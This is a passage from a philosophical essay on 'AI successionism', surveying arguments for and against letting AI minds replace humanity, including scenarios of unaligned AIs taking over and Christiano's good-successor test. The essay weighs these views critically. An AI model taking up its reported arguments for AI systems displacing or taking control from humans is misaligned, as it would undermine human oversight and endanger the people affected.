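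If g is a logarithm instead, humans get half of everything. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so leaving any group with nothing would be infinitely bad. So humanity's share depends almost entirely on which function we choose for g, and Hong leaves that choice open.

Hong also has to say which groups count. The theory becomes utilitarianism if everyone belongs to a single group, and ordinary priority for the worst off if each individual is a separate group. He suggests using features that help explain large differences in well-being. He admits that we may have to rely on our intuitions about fair distribution to pick the groups, and that the theory has some strange results. It can favour adding one mediocre life to a tiny royal family over doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living.

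The theory is impartial in form, since it would protect polar bears from a shopping mall in the same way. But Hong may have been partial in choosing the theory. He adopts the principle that we can't compare worlds containing different groups partly "in the interests of humanity", because it means that we have no reason to create the artificial beings. A Martian with no stake in the matter would want a better reason to accept the principle. A person who loves humanity may also find it odd to defend her own people on the ground that they are inefficient at being happy.

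### Authors who stop short

Most authors whose principles point towards putting humans second don't go as far as Shiller. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) review three recent books about our treatment of animals and machines and find that all three reach moderate conclusions.

The reviewers first suppose that we should care about a being in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain, and that an insect has at least a millionth of a human's capacity. The world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects would then count for at least as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Machines raise a similar problem for people who care about rationality instead of pleasure. If our rationality and emotional depth put us above other animals, it is suspiciously convenient to think that nothing could be above us in the same way. The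 reviewers suggest that we might have a duty to create beings that are above us, "after which we can bow out".

In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that we should take proportionate precautions when a creature might be able to suffer, and that panels of citizens should decide what is proportionate. Reviewers of the book imagine a panel that represents every species according to its numbers and its likely sentience. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that insects had a millionth of our sentience, about a hundred members would represent insects for every one who represented humans. Such a panel might consider it proportionate to raze London to save the animals that die there each year. Ordinary citizens would never agree to this, and the reviewers suspect that Birch is relying on their refusal.

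Jeff Sebo goes further in *The Moral Circle* (2025). He thinks humans may one day have a duty to live mainly in the service of other beings, but for now he recommends only that we put ourselves first less often. In an earlier article he argued that the best future population would probably not consist of beings like us. One of his reasons for keeping humans going in the meantime was that we might settle the galaxy and create many more happy creatures of other kinds. The reviewers say that if his principles are right, his recommendation is like advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves a little less often. In the third book, the anthropologist Webb Keane expects some cultures to treat AI systems almost as gods, but he ends by warning against interfering in other people's ways of life.

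Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that several common principles threaten humanity's usual priority, but one is tempted to accept that humans don't deserve it, while the other would rather reject or qualify the principles. Both positions are reasonable. Keeping the principles but avoiding the conclusion for practical reasons that might soon lapse, such as humanity's usefulness as a caretaker, is less satisfactory.

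Sebo allows some partiality toward those with whom we have social bonds. Someone could therefore agree that the insects' interests outweigh ours in total and still look after her own people first. But she would have to count each human more than a thousand times over to outweigh a thousandfold difference, and few people would defend partiality that strong. She would do better to question the arithmetic, for instance by denying that ten trillion tiny pleasures add up to something more important than a human life.

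### From a birthday party to a movement

The public dispute has mostly been about whether wanting humans to stay in charge is a prejudice. According to Sigal Samuel's report for Vox, *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 because Musk disagreed with his view that we should let digital minds take over. Opposing a takeover needn't be speciesism in Singer's sense, just as a small country can resist annexation by a happier one without thinking that the happier people's interests count for less.

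Samuel describes a growing subculture of "AI successionists", who think artificial intelligence is our rightful heir and we should hand the world over to it, even if we then die out. In September 2025 she attended a New York symposium on the "Worthy Successor", organised by the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, who had held an earlier one. In a report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that we would gladly prefer that it, not humanity, determine the future of life.

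Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York event. Samuel also links the idea to effective accelerationism, a movement founded in 2022 whose followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, has written that the movement has no particular allegiance to biology.

Faggella compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch carrying it. If only consciousness matters, any equally conscious successor will do. But some successionists seem to care about humanity as well. A researcher from a major AI company cheerfully told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans failed to survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would live on. A thorough impartialist wouldn't need this consolation. If the researcher would be less cheerful about equally happy machines that had learned from the writings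 of aliens, he is partial to humanity too, and he differs from Musk only about what counts as continuing it.

The word "us" is a similar problem. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what it refers to when people warn that AI may kill us all, and why it couldn't include AI systems. Perhaps it could if we had lived alongside such systems for centuries, but widening its meaning now would not comfort the people who were about to die.

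Samuel's answer to the successionists is close to Bernard Williams's. She writes that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us." This is a good reply to people who think a better species would be good for the universe itself. It works less well against Shiller, because artificial minds would be valuable to themselves, and he can ask why their view should count for less than ours.

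Others explain the movement's appeal psychologically. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that the risks of AI are painful to think about, and that people find relief in stories where our replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable. This may be true of some successionists, but like the charge of narcissism, it concerns their motives, and a comforting belief can still be correct.

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. If so, a few people would be gambling with everyone else's lives, which they would have no right to do even if they were right that the AIs would be blissful.

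### Extensions of ourselves

Émile Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the new label "AI successionism" hides a larger group. According to Torres, many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successionism but still want posthumans to take over from our biological species. They want these posthumans to be "extensions of us", people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds to computers. AI successionists would instead build new minds from scratch, which would displace us the way an invasive species displaces an island's native species.

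Torres places Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in this larger group because Altman has argued that we must merge with machines to survive. Torres also includes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital copies of human minds might one day help humanity transcend its physical limits. But Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that biological humans should die out. Even Musk, who took humanity's side against Page, has said he founded his brain-chip company to help humanity merge with AI, so being pro-human evidently doesn't have to mean keeping humans as they are.

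For an impartialist, whether a happy mind began as a person or as a program matters only because uploading might save someone's life. It matters a great deal to anyone whose loyalty follows lineage or shared history. Torres thinks the posthumans' origin will make little difference to those who stay biological. Torres finds it totally implausible that the two groups would live side by side, though they could in theory, since we would be useless to the posthumans and would be using up resources they wanted.

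That assumes posthumans would keep us only if we were useful. People look after elderly parents who are no use to them, and posthumans who had once been our friends and children might do the same for us. But rich people have often neglected their poor relations, and the tie would weaken over the centuries. A biologist at the New York symposium said that only a select group of humans would make it through the merger with AI. The people left behind might reasonably doubt that they were part of the "us" he looked forward to seeing extended.

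### Does caution about AI assume a preference for humans?

In 2025 the writer Matthew Barnett made a more careful version of Page's accusation against effective altruists, people who use evidence and calculation to try to do as much good as possible. Many of them argue that human extinction would destroy an immense and valuable future, so even slightly reducing the risk of extinction would justify a long delay in developing AI.

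Barnett replies that this reasoning works for an asteroid, which would leave nothing behind. AIs that wiped us out could still build a civilisation across the galaxies. If their lives were as good as ours, most of the value of the future would survive. He says that anyone who thinks the two disasters are equally bad must be giving special value to the human species, which he describes as an abstract genetic category. He invites readers to replace "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments and notice how parochial they sound.

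He does not favour replacement. He thinks human extinction would be a terrible tragedy for the people who died, and denies only that it would destroy nearly everything of value.

Barnett is right that the argument about the immense future doesn't by itself favour humans, but his opponents can defend delay without favouring humans. Nobody knows whether AIs that took over would be conscious, or happy if they were. Barnett replies that their civilisation might as easily turn out better than ours as worse. But when a choice can't be undone, uncertainty about the outcome is a good reason to wait and learn more. We might even learn how to make artificial minds that were peaceful and content. Barnett answers that people might waste the extra time, and that enforcing a pause would require oppressive controls. He may be right, but that disagreement is about what a delay would achieve, not about species.

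A survey of effective altruists is also evidence against his diagnosis. Of all respondents, 22 per cent agreed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the experiences of digital minds or other non-biological beings, and 47 per cent disagreed. Among those who considered AI risk a top priority, 37 per cent agreed and 30 per cent disagreed. If a preference for humans were the main cause of their worry, we would expect the most worried people to be the least likely to agree.

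Barnett also compares replacement by AI to the passing of generations. Everyone who ran the world in 1850 has died and been replaced by people who didn't exist then, yet nobody calls this a catastrophe. So replacing one set of people with another can't be bad in itself. But the people of 1850 brought up their successors and mostly wanted them to do well. A takeover by AIs that nobody had chosen as heirs would be more like dispossession than inheritance.

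### Preferring one's own kind

In *Why I am not a successionist*, Nina Panickssery (2025) grants that a definition of value that counts only biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because she prefers her own kind, much as she prefers her family to random people with similar traits. She wouldn't kill or sterilise her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She objects to successionists because they deny this preference altogether.

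The family example proves less than it seems to, because it would be wrong to kill or sterilise anybody's relatives for such a purpose. In a more revealing example, she has no objection to apes having slowly evolved into humans, with each generation coming from the last. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and virtuous, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Suppose instead that the chimpanzees die out from a disease. Many people would still think that the chimpanzees had more reason to regret being followed by llamas than by their own descendants, even if the llamas were just as good.

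Panickssery would accept gradual changes to humanity if each generation endorsed them. She might even accept a computer simulation in which accurate copies of her family had descendants who evolved very quickly, as long as every generation really lived. So her "own kind" is a succession of people who each matter to her for their own sake, not the genetic category that Barnett describes.

She says that biology has hardwired her preference into her, but she doesn't claim that the preference is evidence about what is right. The appeal to biology adds nothing to her case, and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect a preference for human strangers anyway. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who opposed him, and worked very hard to suppress it. Someone might also sincerely prefer that all future people be white.

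Unlike Panickssery's, that preference insults people who are alive now and can demand a justification. If no artificial minds exist yet, a preference for human children insults no one, and a mind we never make can't object. But this defence will stop working once there are artificial minds that can understand us. We will then be telling them that we would rather there were no more of them, and they would be entitled to a better justification than that we simply feel that way.

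For now, Panickssery's preference is enough to answer Shiller's conclusion as he states it. He says that replacing ourselves would be good and decent, but not that we must do it. She can decline to give up what she loves most without proving that giving it up would do no good, so they could both be right. Her preference would not refute a utilitarian who thought we were *obliged* to replace ourselves. To answer him, she would need to argue that morality doesn't always require us to produce the best result, or that we owe nothing to beings who will never exist unless we create them.

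### What a preference may ask of other people

In a comment on her essay, Panickssery says it would be strange to tell other people that they should prefer her family to their own. By the same reasoning, she can't say that Page is making a mistake if he doesn't care whether humans are replaced, much less expect an artificial mind to care. Her reason for preferring humans is agent-relative, but she expects most people to share her preference and hopes to work with them to prevent humanity's end.

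She can still object to having Page's choice imposed on her, since he can't have humanity replaced for himself alone. Shiller himself rules out forcing replacement on living people who don't want it. If most people feel as Panickssery does, that rules out replacement for now, and they don't have to justify the feeling first, just as a couple don't need a theory of value to refuse to give up their child for adoption.

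This protection also covers anyone who would rather raise artificial children. Panickssery's preference is no reason to stop them, unless the new beings would endanger other people or crowd them out. One reader of her essay proposed dividing the universe, so that people with ordinary attachments would keep everything within a billion light years and impartial transhumanists would get the rest. Another replied that people with ordinary attachments wouldn't want to risk everything they cared about for someone else's utopia. This is a good reply, because a division is possible only if whoever builds the first very powerful mind can be sure that it will respect the boundary.

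### The living and the species

Panickssery draws little distinction between loyalty to her family and loyalty to humanity, but loyalty to living people can conflict with loyalty to the species. Barnett cares mainly about the living. He thinks that advanced AI could produce cures for many diseases and perhaps for ageing, and that if a pause in its development set medicine back by ten years, around a billion people might die too soon. That figure is probably too high, since roughly 600 million people die in a decade from all causes. He concludes that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent have good personal reasons to want faster AI progress.

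His conclusion depends on whose reasons we consider. A woman of 80 might accept a 10 per cent risk of dying now for medicine that had a good chance of giving her another fifty years. Her eight-year-old grandson would be foolish to take the same risk, because he could wait twenty years for the medicine and still be young. Loyalty to people now alive therefore doesn't settle whether to delay. The grandmother might still want to wait, but for the boy's sake rather than for the survival of *Homo sapiens*.

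Concern for particular people can still keep a species going for a very long time. Parents care about their children, the children want children of their own, and each generation tries to leave the next a decent world. Nobody has to think about the species. But this works only as long as people go on wanting children. Panickssery says that she values her children whether or not they will give her grandchildren, and if they chose to have none, loyalty to them would give her no reason to pressure them.

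Suppose that Shiller's proposal comes about gradually, without anyone being forced. Over several centuries, more and more couples choose to bring up artificial children, whom they love and teach. Eventually only a few thousand humans remain, all of them old, and their artificial grandchildren visit them. It is hard to see what someone loyal to each of these people could object to on their behalf. Panickssery would allow humanity to change if each generation endorsed the next and the next came from it. The old people plainly endorse their grandchildren, so whether she would allow this change depends on whether being brought up by someone counts as coming from them.

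## What a successor would have to share with us

A successor could come from us in every sense and still be a terrible heir. Imagine that humanity has died out peacefully and one of two successors will take its place. One is a machine that was built by human engineers and learned everything it knows from human books. It feels nothing and will turn the galaxy into paperclips. The other is a species that evolved in the sea of a distant moon and has never heard of us. Its members have friends, wonder how the world works, and make a kind of art out of warm and cold currents.

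Most people would rather leave the galaxy to the sea creatures. Lineage and shared history can't explain this, since the machine is closer to us in both. Likeness might explain it, because we too have friends, curiosity and art. Or people may think these things are good, whoever has them.

To separate these explanations, suppose that a race of robots has human faces, works in offices and speaks fluent English, but feels nothing and cares about nothing. These robots share far more traits with us than the sea creatures do, yet hardly anyone would choose them as successors. So we are attracted by likeness in a few respects rather than likeness in general, and we seem to pick those respects because we think they are valuable. We might still think they are valuable only because they are ours, but we need to know what they are before we can judge that.

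### Consciousness and company

The paperclip machine's most obvious defect is that it feels nothing. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, thinks that if consciousness disappeared from the universe for ever, everything of value might be lost. He hopes that consciousness is a basic feature of processing information, in which case any mind clever enough to outcompete us would be conscious. But he worries that only a few kinds of processing may produce it, so the minds that replace us could be brilliant and have no inner life.

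Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, think that even unconscious successors would preserve something of value. They propose humanoid robots as insurance in case a slow catastrophe such as climate change makes the Earth uninhabitable for us. Their model is Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants the robot Klara to learn to impersonate her sick daughter. Real robots might learn a person's voice, knowledge, tastes and affections in the same way. They would probably not be conscious as we are, but Lavazza and Vilaça give them some value for two reasons. The robots could behave morally, even without moral motives, and they might restart life from chemicals and help it evolve until something conscious existed again.

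If the second reason is right, the robots are valuable in the way a seed bank is. The first reason is harder to accept. Klara gives up a part she needs in the hope of saving the girl, and that matters because the girl can live or die, be happy or miserable. If one unconscious robot did the same for another, it is not clear that anyone would be better off.

Alexandre Erler's commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), argues that the case for successors would be far stronger if they were conscious. Erler grants that a person's memories, beliefs and plans might carry on in a machine without consciousness. If that is all survival takes, we could paradoxically survive human extinction. But he asks how many of us would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one with an extraordinary gift for chess or the piano. He also imagines a world full of systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing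 program, which keep advancing science and culture without anyone being conscious of it, and he doubts that such a world would be worth much.

In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) agree that a machine that blindly carried out orders would not preserve the value human beings have. They instead argue for successors that would look after our heritage and create new life that could become conscious, and they suggest hybrids that combine electronics with lab-grown brain tissue. This brings them close to Erler's position, since their case for successors now depends on consciousness.

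Likeness does matter here, as evidence of consciousness. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that we can infer consciousness only from behaviour, in people and machines alike, so the possibility that robots are unconscious should worry us no more than the possibility that our own descendants will be. But I have more than my neighbour's behaviour to go on. She has the same sort of brain as I do, and nobody trained her to sound conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça describe a test that asks a machine, for example, about reincarnation or whether it thinks of itself as something other than its body, and they expect that advanced language models could easily pass it. A machine that has read millions of human descriptions of feelings can describe feelings whether or not it has any, so similar behaviour is much weaker evidence than similarity in what produces the behaviour.

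Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were distinct individuals. Some good things, such as friendship, need more than one person. He adds that if art and music come mostly from our drive to signal to one another, a mind with a very different kind of individuality might have neither, though it would still have physics, since even an AI that only made paperclips would need it. A solitary mind the size of a planet, happily thinking about numbers, would lack a great deal, but its existence would not be worthless. Consciousness is a more plausible requirement for every successor than individuality is.

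### Nearly everything we value

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that a successor would need a great deal more than this. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values reliably and in detail. He imagines minds that value nearly everything we do but leave out one thing:

- A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
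- A mind that wants our feelings, but not what the feelings are about, enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either.
- A mind that places no value on experience makes real discoveries, and nobody is there to enjoy them.

Some people call this view provincial. Yudkowsky answers that he would welcome a galaxy of beings who looked nothing like him and lived for pleasures he couldn't imagine. He expects such a future if things go right, but he denies that it will happen by accident. For example, our particular evolution gave us boredom, and with it a wish for steady novelty for its own sake. Boredom seems like something every intelligent creature would need, but most machines with a fixed goal would try new things only for as long as that was efficient, and would then mostly stick with the best one they had found.

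His argument gives us a practical reason to want successors who share our values, which is that creatures work for what they care about. If nobody with any power cares about friendship, nobody will take the trouble to keep it going. For much the same reason, a gardener hopes that the next owner of her house will like roses. She knows they will be neglected otherwise, and she doesn't need the owner to resemble her in other ways. But a creature doesn't have to share our values for us to judge its life by them. We think it good that a dog is happy, whether or not the dog has any opinion about happiness.

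If that is why shared values matter, it shouldn't matter whether a successor got them from us. Taken literally, Yudkowsky's thesis implies that the sea creatures' future would be almost worthless, because they inherited nothing from human beings. Yet they have much of what he wants to preserve. He could reply that such creatures are very unlikely, but that is a prediction about evolution elsewhere, and social animals there might well develop something like friendship.

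Calling value "fragile" may also be too strong. Each of Yudkowsky's minds lacks a whole dimension of value, which doesn't show that every small change would be ruinous. A species slightly harder to bore than we are, for example, would just reread more novels. Matthew Barnett, in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, suspects that people expect so little of AIs with their own goals because they are picturing a stereotype, usually the paperclip maximiser. He has a point, since a mind that learned from human writing might pick up many human concerns, though it might weigh them oddly.

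Merging with the machines might be one way to make sure that our values survived, but Alexander doubts that it would work. People have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, and he thinks that joining a brain to an AI would take so much rewiring that it would be unclear whether the brain was still yours. In chess, for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster and a program playing together could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If the human part of a merged mind also came to add nothing, minds that kept it would fall behind those that didn't.

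### Would other people pass?

If a successor had to share our values exactly, most human beings would fail as well. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, shows how this distrust could spread from machines to people. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Two sets of values can agree about everyday cases and still lead to utterly different places when someone pursues them to the limit.
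2. Sooner or later, some mind with overwhelming power will pursue its values to the limit.
3. Reality corrects our mistaken beliefs, but nothing corrects our values in the same way. So people who start from different values and think them through may never agree.
4. Human beings do start from different values.
5. So if almost any other person had that much power, the result might be as bad, by my standards, as a galaxy of paperclips.

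A trivial example illustrates the first step. Among the cakes bakers sell, the sweeter ones may well taste better, but someone trying to make the sweetest thing possible would not end up with a cake. Carlsmith borrows Alexander's comparison of moral theories to San Francisco's train lines. The lines share a track through the city, so it doesn't matter which you take there, but then they split and go to opposite ends of the map. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, and a negative utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible, would both cure your toothache. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian would rid it of everything that can suffer.

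Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no contact with reality, two futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If such differences in values are a reason not to trust other people with the galaxy, people shouldn't trust their own future selves with it either, since reading a book or falling in love may shift their values a little.

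Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts that conclusion. It could be avoided if humans would converge on the same values after reflecting for long enough, but Carlsmith observes that nobody has shown this. He thinks it more helpful to notice how much of the trouble comes from the second step. Living together has never depended on our having identical values. It depends partly on laws, rivals and the division of power, which keep any one person from doing what they like with the universe. A balance of power also has to include somebody who cares about good things and is strong enough to protect them, since a galaxy shared between makers of staples and makers of thumbtacks would not be much better than one that belonged to either.

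One reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if powerful beings with other values were bad for us simply because they diluted our influence, population growth would be bad for us too. Each of us would have more say in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, but few of us would be better off there.

How close a successor's values need to be to ours depends on how much power any one of its members will have. People mostly accept leaving the world to grandchildren who disagree with them about religion, sex and music, partly because no single grandchild will get all of it. A mind that was going to rule everything forever would have to meet a much higher standard. Even a mind very like a human's would hardly be reassuring in that role, because no human is fit for it.

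### Doing as we would be done by

Perhaps a successor could have very different tastes as long as it was fair. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether we should ever be happy to hand the universe to an AI that was not trying to do what we want. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an AI that did try to do what we want and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If we score the helpful AI as 1 and extinction as 0, the gamble is worth 0.9, so a good successor's future must be worth more than nine-tenths of the future we could have by keeping control.

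Christiano argues that if such a mind can suffer, we should treat it kindly, but that doesn't mean we should be happy with whatever it would do with the universe. People who think of AIs as our children tend to confuse caring about them with approving of what they would do. He thinks comparing AIs to corporations would be just as accurate, and he imagines an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of some strange equivalent of profit.

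He still thinks some minds with their own goals would be good successors, because of the golden rule. He wants to help people who can never repay him, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed, and he feels similarly about aliens. We have power over the minds we might create only because we got here first. If another civilisation were in our position and could either trust us with its world or run a serious risk of extinction, we would hope it trusted us.

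Christiano develops this into a thought experiment he admits is wildly impractical. A civilisation simulates the evolution of life until intelligent beings appear. It then tests whether they would hand over their own world to trustworthy strangers rather than accept a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and gives them control if they would. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to run the risk. The test keeps out any civilisation that would accept a world without giving one up. If only one in ten passes, the search takes about ten times as much work. Christiano adds that we can't rule out being simulated creatures taking such a test, which would give even a selfish person some reason to be generous.

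Very little in Christiano's proposal depends on resemblance. He doubts that it would matter, for instance, if the simulated beings' planets were all 10 per cent smaller than ours. The beings must share with us a willingness to do for others what they would want done for them. But as *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* remarks, his proposal relies heavily on the word "nice", which he doesn't define precisely.

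Even if we knew that a successor would treat others fairly, we would also need to know what it would do when left alone. A scrupulously fair paperclip maker would keep its promises, never take more than its share, and give up its world to a deserving stranger. But if it inherited an empty galaxy, it would have nobody to be fair to, and it would make paperclips. Handing it the galaxy might still do some good indirectly, if fair-minded beings elsewhere were then more likely to trust creatures like us. That would be a reason to deal with it honourably, but it wouldn't make the paperclips worth having.

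Christiano was very unsure how much value would be left if such a mind took over. He guessed that it might recover a quarter of the value we would otherwise lose, but thought further reflection could move the figure to zero or above 90 per cent. He would much rather we kept control for now, since we could still hand the universe over later, after more thought.

### Someone to carry on

People also hope that whoever comes after them will have some use for what they leave behind. Samuel Scheffler, who proposed that morality permits people to give extra weight to their own concerns, explores this hope in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). By "afterlife" he means only that other people will go on living after we die. He asks you to suppose that you will live to a normal old age, but that thirty days after your death a disaster such as an asteroid strike will kill everyone. Scheffler thinks that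 the news would devastate you even though your own life would be no shorter, and that many of your projects would lose their point.

Some of that distress would be for friends and relatives who were going to die early. So Scheffler also imagines that the human race has become infertile, as in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*. Nobody dies early, but he expects that people would still despair. He conjectures that much of what we value depends on people living after us, including people we will never know.

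Danaher thinks we want successors who see the world roughly as we do, have similar values, and will take our art and knowledge further. He doesn't think they need to share our genes, because the infertility case suggests that we care about the future of strangers' families as well as our own. Artificial offspring could meet these conditions, and might do so better than human children, since they could travel between the stars without air or food and would be less likely to die out. He would keep their abilities within the human range or slightly above it, because he fears that much cleverer beings would lose interest in our projects. He concludes that we have some reason to create them, though not a duty.

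To test this, Danaher reruns the doomsday case with artificial beings as the next generation, and expects us to be just as upset when a meteor destroys them. But we might be upset merely because so many people would die. The infertility case is a better test. Suppose we can have no more children, but Danaher's artificial beings will follow us. An astronomer might cheer up, because the artificial beings would want her observations. A cancer researcher might not, because they would be too robust to get cancer.

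What successors would have to share with us therefore depends on the project. A mathematician needs heirs who can follow a proof, so the sea creatures might serve well. A novelist who writes about childhood would find it harder to reach Danaher's offspring, who could begin life as adults. These reasons for wanting successors like us are agent-relative, and they don't show whose lives would be better.

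Mark Johnston objects that Scheffler's view makes life look like a Ponzi scheme, because each generation needs the next to give its life meaning and the last generation gets none. Danaher thinks it would help if our successors could last indefinitely, but if they can't last for ever, they only postpone the problem.

A better answer is that successors matter for more than the meaning they give our lives. Danaher comes close to suggesting otherwise when he stresses that his argument concerns how future beings affect us, not how they themselves are affected. Someone who wanted successors only to give our lives meaning would deserve the charge of narcissism. She would also have the explanation backwards, since cancer research has a point because patients' lives matter independently of the research. The last generation could have good lives too, though it would have to give up some kinds of project.

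### Choosing the best of us

If we could choose what to pass on, we would presumably leave some things out. Lavazza and Vilaça want their robots to be rational, to dislike harming others and to appreciate what humans appreciate, and they would try to keep out our antisocial tendencies. They also expect there would be too few robots to copy everyone, so somebody would have to decide, for example, whether to copy only young people or whether to exclude criminals. They know people would never agree about this, and suggest leaving the selection to an algorithm that learns from data.

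An algorithm can't select the best traits without some measure of what is best. If its programmers supply the measure, they are the ones deciding which traits are best. The algorithm could instead learn the measure from human choices, but those choices will reflect the same disagreements it was supposed to settle.

Another commentator, Walter Glannon, asked whether creating such successors could produce value at all, and whether incapacity for wrongdoing would make them superior to fallible humans. In reply, Lavazza and Vilaça say that the successors they propose would be fallible too, because human ideas of what is good would shape them. They accept that there is no "view from nowhere" that could provide a universal standard. This is hard to reconcile with a note in their original article, where they suggest that preserving value on Earth is objectively good for every being we can conceive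 of.

### Whose values they are and what they are about

Whether such a standard exists is a question in metaethics, which asks what, if anything, makes moral judgements true. Moral realists think that some things have stance-independent value, meaning that they are good whatever anyone's attitude to them. Anti-realists deny this, and many of them think that what is valuable ultimately depends on what we, or some other beings, care about.

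For a realist, a successor that shares our values is promising only to the extent that our values are correct. Its agreement with us is a sign of worth, just as a new thermometer is probably accurate if it agrees with one we trust. But a successor might disagree with us because it has understood something we missed. The research group Forethought describes a choice between handing power to AIs that roughly mirror human values and handing it to AIs that think deeply and carefully about philosophy. A realist who believes that careful thought tends to uncover moral truth has good reason to prefer the second kind, even if she wouldn't like all their conclusions.

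She should also care how a successor came to agree with us. If two students get the same answer to a hard problem, that is good evidence that they are right, unless one copied from the other. A machine that learned to praise friendship from human books has copied us, so its agreement isn't good evidence that friendship is valuable. The sea creatures formed their friendships independently. Likeness to us is therefore better evidence of worth in strangers like them than in something we made, though perhaps not much better, since evolution might favour friendship in any social animal, whether or not it is good.

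An anti-realist has no outside standard to compare anyone with. When she decides that the sea creatures would be better heirs than the paperclip machine, she relies on attitudes that humans happen to have. Yudkowsky accepts this. He says that any criterion we could use to improve on human morals would itself exist only in human brains, and that this applies even to our most cosmopolitan ideals.

Our values can be about things other than ourselves, so a critic would be wrong to say that we are only admiring our own reflection when we judge every successor by how far it satisfies us. When a woman in Norway sends money to earthquake victims in Peru, she acts on her own concern for them and doesn't have to think about herself at all. Similarly, she could want the galaxy to be full of strange creatures who enjoy their lives and are nothing like her.

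We can test what a wish is about by asking what would satisfy it. Suppose that before a paperclip-maximizing AI takes over, it offers everyone a painless drug that will make them love paperclips. If all we wanted was a future we approved of, we should take the drug. Most people would refuse, because it would do nothing for friendship, curiosity or art. They want those things to exist, even if they could be made to approve of a future without them.

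Some wishes are narcissistic because they are about the person who has them. A man who wants our successors to put up statues of him, or to be human simply because he is, can't defend himself by pointing out that everybody's values are their own. Anti-realism doesn't make all valuing narcissistic, but we still have to look at what each person wants to tell whether theirs is.

Anti-realism has an uncomfortable consequence. A machine devoted to paperclips would rank the successors the other way round, and an anti-realist can't say that it had overlooked some fact about value, only that it doesn't care about what she cares about. A realist can say that the machine is wrong, though this wouldn't change its mind either. But our inability to convince it is no reason for us to value friendship less.

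Realists and anti-realists may differ less than they seem to over a successor whose way of life no human could ever learn to appreciate. Suppose the sea creatures care most about something we have no word for, and even the best efforts to explain it don't make us care about it. An anti-realist can still be glad that they have it, because she may value other creatures' getting what matters to them, as we are glad to see a dog with a stick. A realist can add that it may be magnificent in itself, and better than anything we have ever done. But the realist couldn't tell whether it was, so if she had to choose humanity's heirs, she would have to rely on the good she could recognise.

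## Distant descendants: concern that shrinks with connection

Suppose two hundred generations follow ours. Each raises the next and passes on nearly everything, including its language, jokes and ideas of decency, but drops or alters a little. Parents and children always understand one another. But after five thousand years the changes have added up, and the last generation would find us as strange as we would find sea creatures that make art out of warm and cold currents. Anyone who favours successors because of their connection to us has to decide how much of that connection is left by then.

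Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Parfit was writing about single lives, but this case needs the same distinction. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as a memory, or an intention that someone later carries out. It comes in degrees and can fade to nothing. It is strong when a person has, from one day to the next, at least half as many direct links as nearly everybody has. Continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. In an example from Thomas Reid, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, becomes an officer who remembers the flogging, and then becomes a general who remembers being that officer but has forgotten the flogging. The general is continuous with the boy even if hardly any direct links remain.

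The two-hundredth generation is likewise continuous with ours but barely connected to it. Parfit thought that a man could reasonably care less about the person he will be in forty years if the links between them will be weaker by then. A boy who starts smoking, for example, may care little about the old man he will become. Parfit suggests that the boy should then think of the old man like another person, and it is wrong to give another person cancer. So special concern may fade with connectedness, but the boy still owes the old man what he owes anyone.

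In *Unselfishness* (1975), Nicholas Rescher defended sharing in other people's good to different degrees, depending on how we are related to them. Distant posterity would rank low on any such scale, since it is hard to love people who will be born many generations from now. But that only shows the limits of our sympathy, and people may have claims on us even when we feel little sympathy for them.

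### A discount for kinship

Economists who compare present costs with future benefits often give people's welfare less weight merely because it comes later. In assessing climate policy, William Nordhaus reduced that weight by 1.5 per cent a year. Nicholas Stern reduced it by 0.1 per cent a year, and only to allow for the chance that humanity dies out first. Most moral philosophers side with Stern. Simon Caney, for example, argues that a person's place in time is the wrong sort of feature to lower her moral status.

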